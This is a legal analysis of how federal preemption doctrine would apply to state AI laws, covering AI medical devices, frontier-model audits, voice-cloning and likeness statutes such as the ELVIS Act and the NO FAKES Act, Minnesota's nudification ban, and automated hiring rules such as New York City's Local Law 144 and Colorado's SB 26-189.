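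According to the majority, a federal agency's specific decision about a product can displace a state's requirement for a different warning about the same risk, but general federal oversight of the industry seldom can. Under the generic-drug cases, a federal rule that fixes a warning's exact wording can also displace the state's requirement, even if the agency never considered whether a stronger warning was needed.

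The law firm Reed Smith (2026), which defends medical manufacturers, expects *Durnell* to help them too because the preemption clause for medical devices is so similar. It also argues that claims over Roundup's design should now fail, as design claims did in *Riegel*. The argument about design goes too far, because the device clause covers safety and effectiveness in general, while the pesticide clause covers only "labeling or packaging". States can still regulate the sale or use of pesticides, and the *Durnell* majority noted that a state could ban one outright, so Missouri may prohibit Roundup even though it may not require a cancer warning on it.

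An AI statute that preempted only state disclosure rules would leave a similar gap. A state might be unable to require a vendor to publish the error rates of its hiring software, yet still be able to ban employers from using it. Companies may prefer a disclosure rule to a ban, so a narrow preemption clause could leave states with only the harsher option.

The justices have also disagreed about whether juries improve on an agency's work. In *Wyeth*, the majority noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers knew more about their products than the agency did. It said lawsuits could uncover hidden dangers and encourage companies to report them. Breyer added that lawsuits might also raise prices so much that some patients could not get the drugs they needed.

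In *Durnell*, Kavanaugh thought the federal system could deal with new risks by itself. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, the EPA must review each registration every 15 years, and anyone can petition the agency and challenge its answer in court. Few of these safeguards exist for AI, and a 15-year review cycle would be far too slow for a model that its developer updates every few months. Federal approval of an AI product should displace state law only if the agency keeps checking the product after release.

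### AI-enabled medical devices

Medicine is the main area where federal officials already review AI products before sale. Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for strokes on brain scans. The software misses more strokes in older patients because its training data included few older people. A patient injured by a missed stroke sues the manufacturer for failing to warn of this weakness. The patient's chances of winning depend heavily on how the software reached the market.

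| Route to market | What the FDA decided | Would the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The software is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale | Probably, under *Lohr* |
| De Novo classification | A new type of device is safe enough if it meets certain controls | Uncertain; it depends on how specific the controls are |
| Full premarket approval | This device and its label are safe and effective | Probably not, under *Riegel* and *Durnell* |

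The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, the great majority through 510(k) clearance. Federal preemption therefore protects far fewer manufacturers of medical AI than people might assume from the phrase "FDA-cleared". A manufacturer of cleared software could argue that FDA reviews have become more thorough since *Lohr*, but it would still have to show that the agency had imposed a requirement specific to its product, beyond finding the product similar to another one.

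The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA may set controls for the whole type, such as requiring manufacturers to test their software on patients of different ages and report the results on the label. If a control specified how to report accuracy for older patients, the manufacturer could plausibly argue that a state may not demand a different warning. A general instruction to describe the software's limitations would give the manufacturer much less protection.

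Software also changes more often than a catheter. Since 2022 a federal statute has let the FDA authorise a plan for future updates, so the manufacturer does not need permission for each one. If the manufacturer retrained its stroke software outside the authorised plan, an injured patient could argue that state law was only enforcing a federal requirement, not adding to it. Reed Smith stresses that *Riegel* never decided whether such parallel claims survive. But *Durnell* does not rule them out, because Kavanaugh distinguished between using the approved label and departing from it.

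Some medical software needs no FDA review because it is not a device. A 2016 statute excludes billing and other administrative software, for example, so its makers cannot use the device clause as a defence. State rules for doctors and hospitals also look safer from preemption than rules for manufacturers. A requirement that doctors tell patients when AI has read their scans regulates medical practice and requires no change to the device or its label.

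### Audits and safety frameworks for frontier models

No federal agency approves frontier models the way the FDA approves drugs. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside audits, rely more on disclosure and checking than on approval. A developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for and responds to catastrophic risks, and an auditor would examine the developer's practices. If someone sued over harm from a model, the developer might argue that the framework and a clean audit had set the federal standard.

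A duty to publish a framework would certainly be a federal requirement, so if Congress copied the pesticide clause, a state could not require developers to add topics to the published document. The framework's contents would not be federal requirements in the same way, because the developer writes them. Under the original pesticide statute of 1947, the federal government had to register almost any product whose manufacturer applied, so registration did not show that the product complied with the law. Filing a framework with an agency that has no power to reject it would likewise not show that the safeguards were adequate.

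The developer's argument would be stronger if federal law also penalised it for departing from its own framework, because the framework would then bind it while in force. But a developer that could rewrite the framework at any time would resemble Wyeth, which could strengthen its label, so it could not claim that federal law had stopped it from testing more carefully. It would need an express preemption clause covering state safety duties, since a clause limited to disclosure would not reach a negligence claim about testing.

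An audit adds independent scrutiny, but not necessarily a federal decision. When the government licenses an auditor, it vouches for the auditor's competence without endorsing every conclusion the auditor reaches. Auditors might also check only whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether the framework was good enough. In *Riegel* and *Durnell*, federal officials had themselves judged the product's safety or the adequacy of its warnings. A private auditor's report would be a weak substitute for that judgment unless a federal agency reviewed the report and adopted its findings in a binding decision.

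Congress could create something closer to drug approval by requiring an agency to find a model's safeguards adequate before release and forbidding the developer to change them without permission. If the law also included a preemption clause like the one for pesticides, *Durnell* would give the developer a powerful defence against a state that demanded different safeguards. The Senate negotiators' draft appears to let the government block unsafe models, but allowing a release is not the same as finding the model safe. After *Albrecht*, a developer relying on implied preemption would want a written record showing that the agency had considered and prohibited the particular safeguard the state demanded.

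Even full federal approval would cover only the risks the agency had reviewed. A finding that a model gives no significant help to someone building a biological weapon would not settle whether software built on that model ranks job applicants fairly, prices insurance lawfully or copies a singer's voice without consent. *Bates* suggests that state claims on those subjects would survive unless Congress wrote a preemption clause broad enough to cover them.

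A clean audit could still help a developer in court even if it didn't preempt the lawsuit. The judge in Levine's trial told the jury that it could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warning was adequate. A developer sued for negligence could use a good audit as evidence that it took care. If the audit was bad, the injured person could use it to show that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

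## Laws on AI copies of voices and likenesses

No federal agency approves voice clones before their release, so a company that sells them cannot use the defence that worked for Monsanto. But it has other federal defences, because copyright law, the statute that protects internet platforms and the First Amendment all limit what states can do about digital replicas. The NO FAKES Act, a pending federal bill, would replace some state laws with a national right.

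### What the state laws forbid

Most states have long recognised a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It mainly covers advertising and merchandise, so it gives a singer less protection when a stranger releases a new song in a copy of her voice. Several states have recently passed laws to strengthen protection against this kind of copying.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice. It defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify as a particular person's, even if it is simulated. One clause makes people liable if they publish, perform or distribute someone's voice or likeness knowing that the person has not authorised it. Another makes them liable for offering software, or any other technology, whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation.

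The person copied can seek an injunction, damages and the profits from the copy. A record company that has an exclusive contract with the singer can also sue, which makes enforcement more likely because labels can afford litigation. The act exempts news reporting, criticism, parody and some other uses, to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

The tool-maker clause clearly covers an app that sings only in one country star's voice without her consent. It is unclear whether it also covers the many apps that copy whatever voice the user uploads. Their main function is copying voices, but most of their customers may be copying their own voices or those of people who agreed. A court could reasonably treat unauthorised copying as a misuse of such an app rather than its primary purpose.

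California passed two narrower laws that took effect on January 1, 2025. AB 2602 covers contract terms that let a company use a performer's digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Courts may not enforce such a term if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiations. AB 1836 protects celebrities for 70 years after their deaths. Anyone who puts a digital replica of one in a film or sound recording without the heirs' consent owes the heirs at least $10,000.

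In 2024, Illinois passed a contract law much like AB 2602. It also amended its right-of-publicity statute so that, from January 2025, people can sue anyone who knowingly distributes an unauthorised replica of them. They can also sue anyone who materially contributes to or induces a violation while actually knowing about it.

Since 2021, New York has given performers' heirs rights over digital replicas for 40 years after the performer's death. Since January 2025, a contract law like California's has also protected living performers. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed two more bills. One strengthened the requirement to get the heirs' consent. The other, in force since June 2026, makes advertisers disclose when they use a "synthetic performer", meaning an AI-made person whom viewers would not recognise as a real individual. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for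 each later one.

If a company clones a living New Yorker's voice, that person can also rely on a 1903 privacy statute, which now bans the unauthorised use of a person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade.

### Whether copyright law preempts claims over a voice

Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, if they concern the kinds of work that copyright covers, such as songs and sound recordings. The Ninth Circuit has considered that clause in cases brought by two singers, with opposite results.

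In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her songs in a car commercial. After her manager refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. Ford had permission to use the song, but the court still let Midler sue under California common law because copyright protects songs and recordings, not voices.

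In *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2006), the court held that federal law preempted Debra Laws's claim over a short sample of one of her recordings. Sony had used the sample in a song by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J, under a licence from the company that controlled the recording. The court found that she was in substance objecting to the use of the recording, which is a copyright matter.

A voice clone resembles both cases because the developer trains the software on recordings, but the result is a new performance that need not contain any of them. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the copyright in a recording does not extend to a separate recording that merely imitates it. An AI company could argue that Congress thereby permitted imitation and that states may not ban it. Performers have a better argument, because section 301 preempts only rights equivalent to copyright, and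 copyright gives nobody a right to stop such imitations.

In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, applied section 114(b) to cloned voices in *Lehrman v. Lovo*. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage had sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr to buyers who allegedly promised to use them only for research or internal tests. The actors say the AI company Lovo used the recordings to clone their voices and sold the clones under invented names. Lehrman learned of his clone when he heard what sounded like his own voice on a podcast.

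Oetken dismissed the claim that the clones infringed the copyright in the recordings, because copyright does not cover imitations. But he let the actors proceed under the 1903 privacy statute, which he read as covering AI copies of a voice, and under New York's consumer protection law. He also allowed a narrower copyright claim over the alleged use of an original recording. At that early stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the actors still had to prove their case.

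The ruling also helps performers if Congress preempts state AI laws. New York's privacy law does not mention AI, so it is a generally applicable law, which the main House proposals have all exempted. Voice actors could probably keep using it even if Congress suspended every statute written for digital replicas. The law covers only advertising and trade, so it would do little against a fan who posts a cloned song for free.

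*Laws* could still defeat claims by singers whose record companies cooperate with AI developers. Suppose a label licenses a singer's recordings to a company that trains a model to sing in her voice. If she sues over the training, the company can argue that she is objecting to a licensed use of recordings, as Laws did. The argument should fail if she sues over a new song she never sang, because owning the recordings does not mean the label owns her voice.

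### Section 230 and the platforms that host copies

The person who makes a clone is often anonymous or has no money, so victims may prefer to sue the platform that hosts it. Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, usually blocks such suits. It bars courts from treating an internet service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it expressly preempts inconsistent state law. But it leaves in place "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this exception covers state laws, such as those on the right of publicity.

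In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites that had allegedly stolen its pictures. One of its claims was based on the models' rights of publicity. The Ninth Circuit held that section 230 barred that claim because the section's exception for intellectual property law covers only federal law. The court reasoned that state laws vary widely, and that exposing websites to all of them would defeat Congress's aim of protecting the internet from state regulation.

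Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, discovered that advertisers had used a security-camera photograph of her without permission, including in a dating-service advertisement on Facebook. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit ruled 2 to 1 that she could sue the company under Pennsylvania law, because Section 230's exception for intellectual property refers to "any law" and is not limited to federal law.

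The Third Circuit's reading fits the text better. The Ninth Circuit's practical concern was sound, but the Supreme Court gave a similar concern little weight in *Montgomery*, the trucking case. Until the justices resolve the split, a singer who sues a platform under Tennessee's ELVIS Act could win in the Third Circuit but lose in the Ninth. Tennessee is in the Sixth Circuit, which does not appear to have decided the question.

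A company whose own software generates the copy has a weaker claim to immunity, because Section 230 does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content. A voice generator produces the sound, even if the user chooses the words.

Section 230 has already preempted one state law on digital replicas. In 2024 the satirist Christopher Kohls made a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. He challenged two laws on election deepfakes that California passed that year, including AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez, a federal trial judge in Sacramento, held in August 2025 that section 230 preempted AB 2655. Section 230's intellectual-property exception would not cover AB 2655 even on the Third Circuit's reading, because the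 law protected voters and gave nobody a property right in a voice.

### Where the First Amendment limits these laws

California's second election law, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed such videos. Mendez struck it down under the First Amendment in the same month. The law prohibited deceptive content only if it was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, so it allowed fakes that flattered a candidate. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a label, but a label of the required size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

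Laws that protect performers have a firmer basis. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Supreme Court let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act without his consent. The First Amendment did not protect the station, because the broadcast threatened his livelihood. A cloned voice that replaces a singer's work poses the same threat to the singer. The ELVIS Act needs its exception for parody because a cloned voice that ridicules a politician has much stronger constitutional protection.

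Minnesota tried to stop harmful copies by regulating the tools that make them. Its ban on "nudification", HF 1606, took effect on August 1, 2026. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts if the original photograph does not show them. Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) reports penalties of up to $500,000 and xAI's claim that a company can be liable even if it neither knew about the image nor intended it.

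xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law restricts protected speech and covers too much of it. The company says its image generator, Grok Imagine, already has strong protections against sexualised pictures of real people, and it has sued users who allegedly evaded them. Minnesota answers that products like Grok Imagine produce a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material.

The Justice Department was more cautious than in Colorado, where it had joined xAI's lawsuit as a party. On August 18 it filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views in a lawsuit it hasn't joined. Constantin reports that the department supported xAI's challenge but took no side on whether to block the law while the case continued. The department argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

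Neither point establishes preemption. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not regulate the tools that make the images and has no clause barring stricter state laws. A company can obey both statutes. The worry about slowing the industry is only a policy preference, which after *Hencely* is a poor basis for displacing state law. xAI's case rests on the First Amendment, and AI Challenge Watch lists no preemption claim.

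On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification apps, so the state could fine companies while xAI's lawsuit continued, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Frank thought xAI had waited too long by suing nearly three months after the bill became law, and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state.

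The Eighth Circuit disagreed about the need for immediate relief and on October 2 put the law on hold while xAI pursues its challenge. The order does not decide whether the ban is constitutional, but courts seldom grant such orders unless they think the challenger has a serious argument.

The law's strict liability is probably its weakest feature. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require proof that he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that a bookseller facing that risk would stock only books he had inspected, so customers would lose access to lawful ones. xAI can argue that a developer liable for every prohibited image its users create will block many lawful images too. Minnesota can reply that a developer designs its own filters, while a bookseller does not write the books. The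 state could make the law considerably easier to defend by penalising only companies that know their tools produce such images and fail to take reasonable precautions.

### The NO FAKES Act

Senators first circulated a draft of the NO FAKES Act in 2023. The current version, introduced in May 2026, is the bill's fourth, and Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* suggested that new backers in media and technology might give it its best chance yet. According to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18. But Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) described this as the latest episode in his long dispute with Marsha Blackburn over AI regulation. Like the other pending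 bills, it has until January to pass.

The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. People could license the right for up to ten years at a time but could not sell it during their lives. After a person's death, their heirs would hold the right for ten years and could renew it every five years, up to 70 years in total, as long as they kept using the person's voice or likeness publicly.

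Like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the bill has a use clause and a tool-maker clause. The use clause covers anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised replica available to the public. Labelling the replica as AI-made is no defence. The tool-maker clause covers products primarily designed, or marketed, to copy "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without permission, and products that have little other commercial use. An app that copies any voice a user uploads would usually escape liability under this clause, but it is unclear whether it would under Tennessee's law.

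The committee added a protection for people who create a fictional voice that sounds like a real person's. They are not liable if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the real person either is not publicly known or has a voice with no commercial value.

Damages start at $5,000 per work for an individual and $25,000 for a company. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Platforms can avoid liability by removing a replica promptly after a complaint. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) presents this removal duty as central to the bill. Sites that host user uploads must also remove identical copies that people post later.

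EFF objects that this would create "another layer of internet censorship" instead of addressing the real privacy harms (Trendacosta, 2026, *Tell Congress*). The procedure partly supports this concern. To contest a removal, the person who posted the video must send a notarized counter-notice, and even then the platform may choose not to restore the video. Many people who post lawful parodies will not bother. The bill does impose a $25,000 penalty for knowingly false complaints, including those made without considering the exceptions in good faith. That should deter record labels and studios, but a parodist would have to go to court to collect.

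The bill would also settle the section 230 dispute for claims brought under it. Its text classifies it as a law pertaining to intellectual property, and because it is federal, it would qualify for section 230's intellectual property exception in both the Third and Ninth Circuits. The circuits would still be split over state claims against platforms.

### Which state laws the bill would replace

The bill would preempt any state cause of action that protects a person's "voice and visual likeness rights in connection with a digital replica" in an expressive work, with three exceptions. Claims over digital replicas would survive if they arise under statutes or common law that existed on January 2, 2025. Statutes that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas would survive whenever a state passed them. Claims against the makers of replica tools would also survive if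 those claims existed on January 2, 2025.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, says the bill preempts "future state laws", and Holland & Knight (2026) describes it the same way. That description is slightly misleading because the cut-off date is January 2, 2025, so laws that states passed in 2025 and 2026 would count as future ones. The date seems carefully chosen, since several of the California, Illinois and New York provisions took effect one day earlier.

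| State law | Would it survive the NO FAKES Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act, both clauses | Yes | In force before the cut-off |
| California AB 1836 | Yes | In force one day before the cut-off |
| New York heirs' right, as amended in December 2025 | Uncertain | The claim is older than the cut-off, but the amendment is not |
| New York rule on synthetic performers | Almost certainly | It covers advertisements and protects no real person's likeness |
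| Minnesota nudification ban | Probably | Its purpose is to prevent abuse, and an exception covers some of the images |
| A 2027 law requiring consent for cloned voices in songs | No | It protects likeness rights in expressive works and is too late |

New York's amendment shows why it is hard to preserve state law as it stood on a particular day. A film studio sued by a dead actor's heirs would argue that the amended claim did not exist in January 2025. The heirs could not simply rely on the earlier version, because the legislature has replaced it. A sensible court would let them sue whenever the old and new versions both covered the studio's conduct, much as the Ninth Circuit kept the valid part of California's financial privacy law. But Congress could avoid the problem by stating that later amendments do not end an older law's protection from preemption.

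Minnesota would face a different problem, because the federal bill's exception for sexual images borrows its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from federal criminal law. That definition covers sexual acts and the lascivious display of the genitals. HF 1606 also forbids tools to produce pictures that simply show someone undressed, and these may fall outside the exception. xAI could therefore argue that the federal bill preempts part of the ban. Minnesota would answer that HF 1606 creates no right to license one's likeness, and that a private fake made with an app is hardly an expressive work. Minnesota has the better argument, but the exception would protect the ban much more reliably if it referred to intimate images in general.

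The words "expressive work" also leave states considerable freedom. The bill does not define the term, but it would naturally cover songs, films and video games but not a fraudulent phone call, so states could probably still pass new laws on scams that use cloned voices. It is less clear whether advertisements are expressive works, because some tell stories or contain songs.

Tennessee's tool-maker clause would survive even though it may cover more products than the federal one. The bill's safe harbour for general-purpose tools bars liability only "under this section", so it does not exempt app developers from older state laws.

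### The ELVIS Act under a development-only clause

Whether Tennessee's law survives would depend largely on its date under the NO FAKES Act, and on whether it specifically regulates the development of an AI model under a clause like section 121 of the Great American AI Act. Suppose a company trains a model on a singer's albums without her consent and sells access to the model. A customer then uses it to make a fake duet and posts the duet online.

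The singer's claim against the customer under the use clause would easily survive preemption, because he published a song and did not develop anything. The clause would apply in the same way if he had edited old recordings by hand, so there is also a good argument that it is a law of general applicability. If the company had posted sample songs to advertise its product, she could also sue the company under the clause.

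Her claim against the company for selling the tool is more open to challenge. The company would argue that a model's primary function depends on how its developer trains it, so a law that applies because of that function regulates training. It could add that development, as section 121 defines it, includes deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and that Tennessee has taken this decision away from developers.

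Tennessee should still win, because the tool-maker clause applies only when someone makes the technology available. A company could train the same model and keep it in a laboratory without breaking the law. Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce illegal deepfakes, by contrast, regulates development itself. The company's argument about release decisions is also too broad. Every limit on selling a finished product affects the decision to release it, so the argument would preempt all such limits, even though section 121 expressly preserves state laws on deployment.

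The tool-maker clause would probably survive even if judges looked at its practical effects, as Bullock expects them to. A general voice-cloning service can require proof that the speaker consents and block attempts to copy famous singers without retraining its model. A company whose model copies only one singer can buy a licence or stop selling the model.

Fine-tuning makes the line harder to draw. Suppose the customer downloads a general voice model and trains it further on the singer's albums. Section 121 counts fine-tuning as development, so he could claim its protection for that step. The tool-maker clause would apply to him only if he shared the resulting model, and the use clause only if he released the song.

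The risk of preemption also depends on the remedy. Damages for selling an unauthorised clone don't restrict how the company builds its models. An order to retrain the model without the singer's albums would regulate development directly, and the company would have a strong argument that section 121 forbids it. A Tennessee judge could avoid that dispute by ordering the company to stop offering her voice.

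## Laws on automated hiring tools

Unlike Tennessee's tool-maker clause, hiring laws put most duties on the businesses that use the software. This makes the laws harder to carry out because employers usually rent the software from a vendor and often lack the data needed to test it.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. It covers software that employers in the city use to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgment about whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that software meets this test under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

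An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates in the city about it and list the characteristics it assesses. The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

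The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

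Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, though it does not prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

### Whether Local Law 144 works

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that only 18 of the employers had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

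These numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters give the software too little weight for the law to apply. Two employers could use the same product slightly differently, and only one would need an audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

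Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers with low ratios have a reason to hide them. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the published figures as evidence could cost much more. In a related study, some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them.

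Gerchick and colleagues collected a larger set of 116 audits, published up to early November 2024, and found that 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because each audit reports many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be counted. The bigger problem was that in 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants.

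Missing data can change an impact ratio a great deal. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also screened 50 people who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to about 0.53. If it had advanced them instead, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios they could test could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent.

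Some audits gave little information about real hiring. A few used test data, including applicant scores from a random number generator. Others pooled results from several employers, so readers could not tell how the tool had performed at the company that posted the audit.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The responsible city department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. According to DLA Piper, the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

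Nobody has measured whether employers subject to Local Law 144 discriminate less than they did before, so this evidence doesn't prove that bias audits cannot work. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, which suggests that the law changed at least some behaviour. But the evidence suggests that applicants would lose less if Congress preempted the law than its text implies. They would lose more if Congress preempted an audit law with a clear scope and a regulator that checked compliance.

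### Illinois, California and Connecticut

Illinois took a different approach in HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act and requires no audit. Since January 1, 2026, the act has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban covers decisions including recruitment, promotion, discipline and dismissal. It applies when AI has a discriminatory effect, even if the employer did not intend one. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic.

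The Illinois ban is especially valuable to older applicants. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a job advertised for people with no more than seven years' experience. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, held that federal age-discrimination law does not let applicants challenge a neutral requirement merely because it excludes more older people. A similar applicant rejected by software in Chicago could now bring a claim under HB 3773.

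In 2025, California's Civil Rights Council adopted regulations that apply the state's existing Fair Employment and Housing Act to automated decisions. They took effect on October 1 and confirm that an employer may not use an automated system that discriminates on a ground the act protects. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. The regulations do not require bias testing, but they give employers a reason to do it, because a court may consider whether an employer tested its system, how well, and how it responded to the results.

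The regulations also define an employer's "agent" to include a company that screens applicants for the employer, with or without automated tools. This definition builds on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision which held that a business acting as an employer's agent can itself be liable under the act. A software vendor in California may therefore have to defend its product in court alongside the employer that used it.

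The employment duty already in force under Connecticut's SB 5 requires employers to disclose AI's part in mass layoffs. That part may be unclear if a company has slowly shifted work to software over several years. The federal WARN Act, which requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of such layoffs, is unlikely to preempt the disclosure duty, because Congress made the Act's rights for workers additional to those under other laws.

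### Colorado's SB 26-189

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* imposes the fullest set of duties. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and covers employment, insurance, lending, housing and several other fields. Suppose a warehouse company in Denver uses software to rank 500 applicants and interviews the top 50.

Before using the software, the company must clearly notify applicants that the software will play a part in the decision. A prominent notice on the application page is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the company must explain in plain language what it decided and what role the software played. It must also tell the applicant how to find out more, including the name of the software and the types and sources of personal data it used.

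A rejected applicant can then ask the company how to correct inaccurate personal data, and can request human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and may not default to the software's ranking. But the company has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 450 rejected applicants requested review, the company might argue that rereading every application would defeat the purpose of buying the software. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by January 1, and those rules could settle how much review is reasonable.

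The vendor must also give the employer a description of the software's intended uses, its known limitations and, as far as the vendor knows, the categories of data used to train it. The vendor must supply instructions for monitoring the software and reviewing its results, and tell the employer about important updates.

Colorado's definition of covered tools closes part of the gap that weakened New York City's law. It includes software whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants. An employer therefore cannot avoid the law by giving interviews more weight than the software's score. But Colorado requires no bias audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), legislators also removed the 2024 act's requirements for risk management and impact assessments.

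Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The agreement in *xAI v. Weiser*, described earlier, may delay enforcement further. Applicants cannot sue over a missing notice, but they can still sue for discrimination under existing state law. In those cases, the court divides fault between the employer and the vendor, and neither may use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

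### Whether Title VII preempts bias rules

Opponents of these laws may not need a new federal statute, because they could argue that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already preempts such laws. Title VII bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Its savings clause, section 708, keeps state and local laws in force unless they purport "to require or permit" something that Title VII forbids. The clause was written to protect stronger civil-rights laws, but opponents could also use its exception to challenge rules on biased software.

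The argument starts from Title VII, which forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race, even to help a disadvantaged group. Since 1991 it has also forbidden them to adjust test scores or use different pass marks by race or sex. On this view, an employer that must measure racial disparities and answer for them will be tempted to break these rules, so a state law that creates the temptation requires or permits unlawful discrimination and loses the protection of section 708.

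*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this argument some support. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and the city feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that discarding the results was itself racial discrimination, because the city had no strong basis for believing it would have lost that lawsuit. An employer that overrode its software's rankings because it disliked their racial balance could also be found to have discriminated.

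The Justice Department went further in an opinion of June 9, 2026, concluding that federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making" (quoted in Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The disparate impact rule prohibits neutral practices that needlessly exclude a protected group. The department wanted such claims to succeed only where a practice suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it proposed that courts presume employers' selection procedures to be related to the job.

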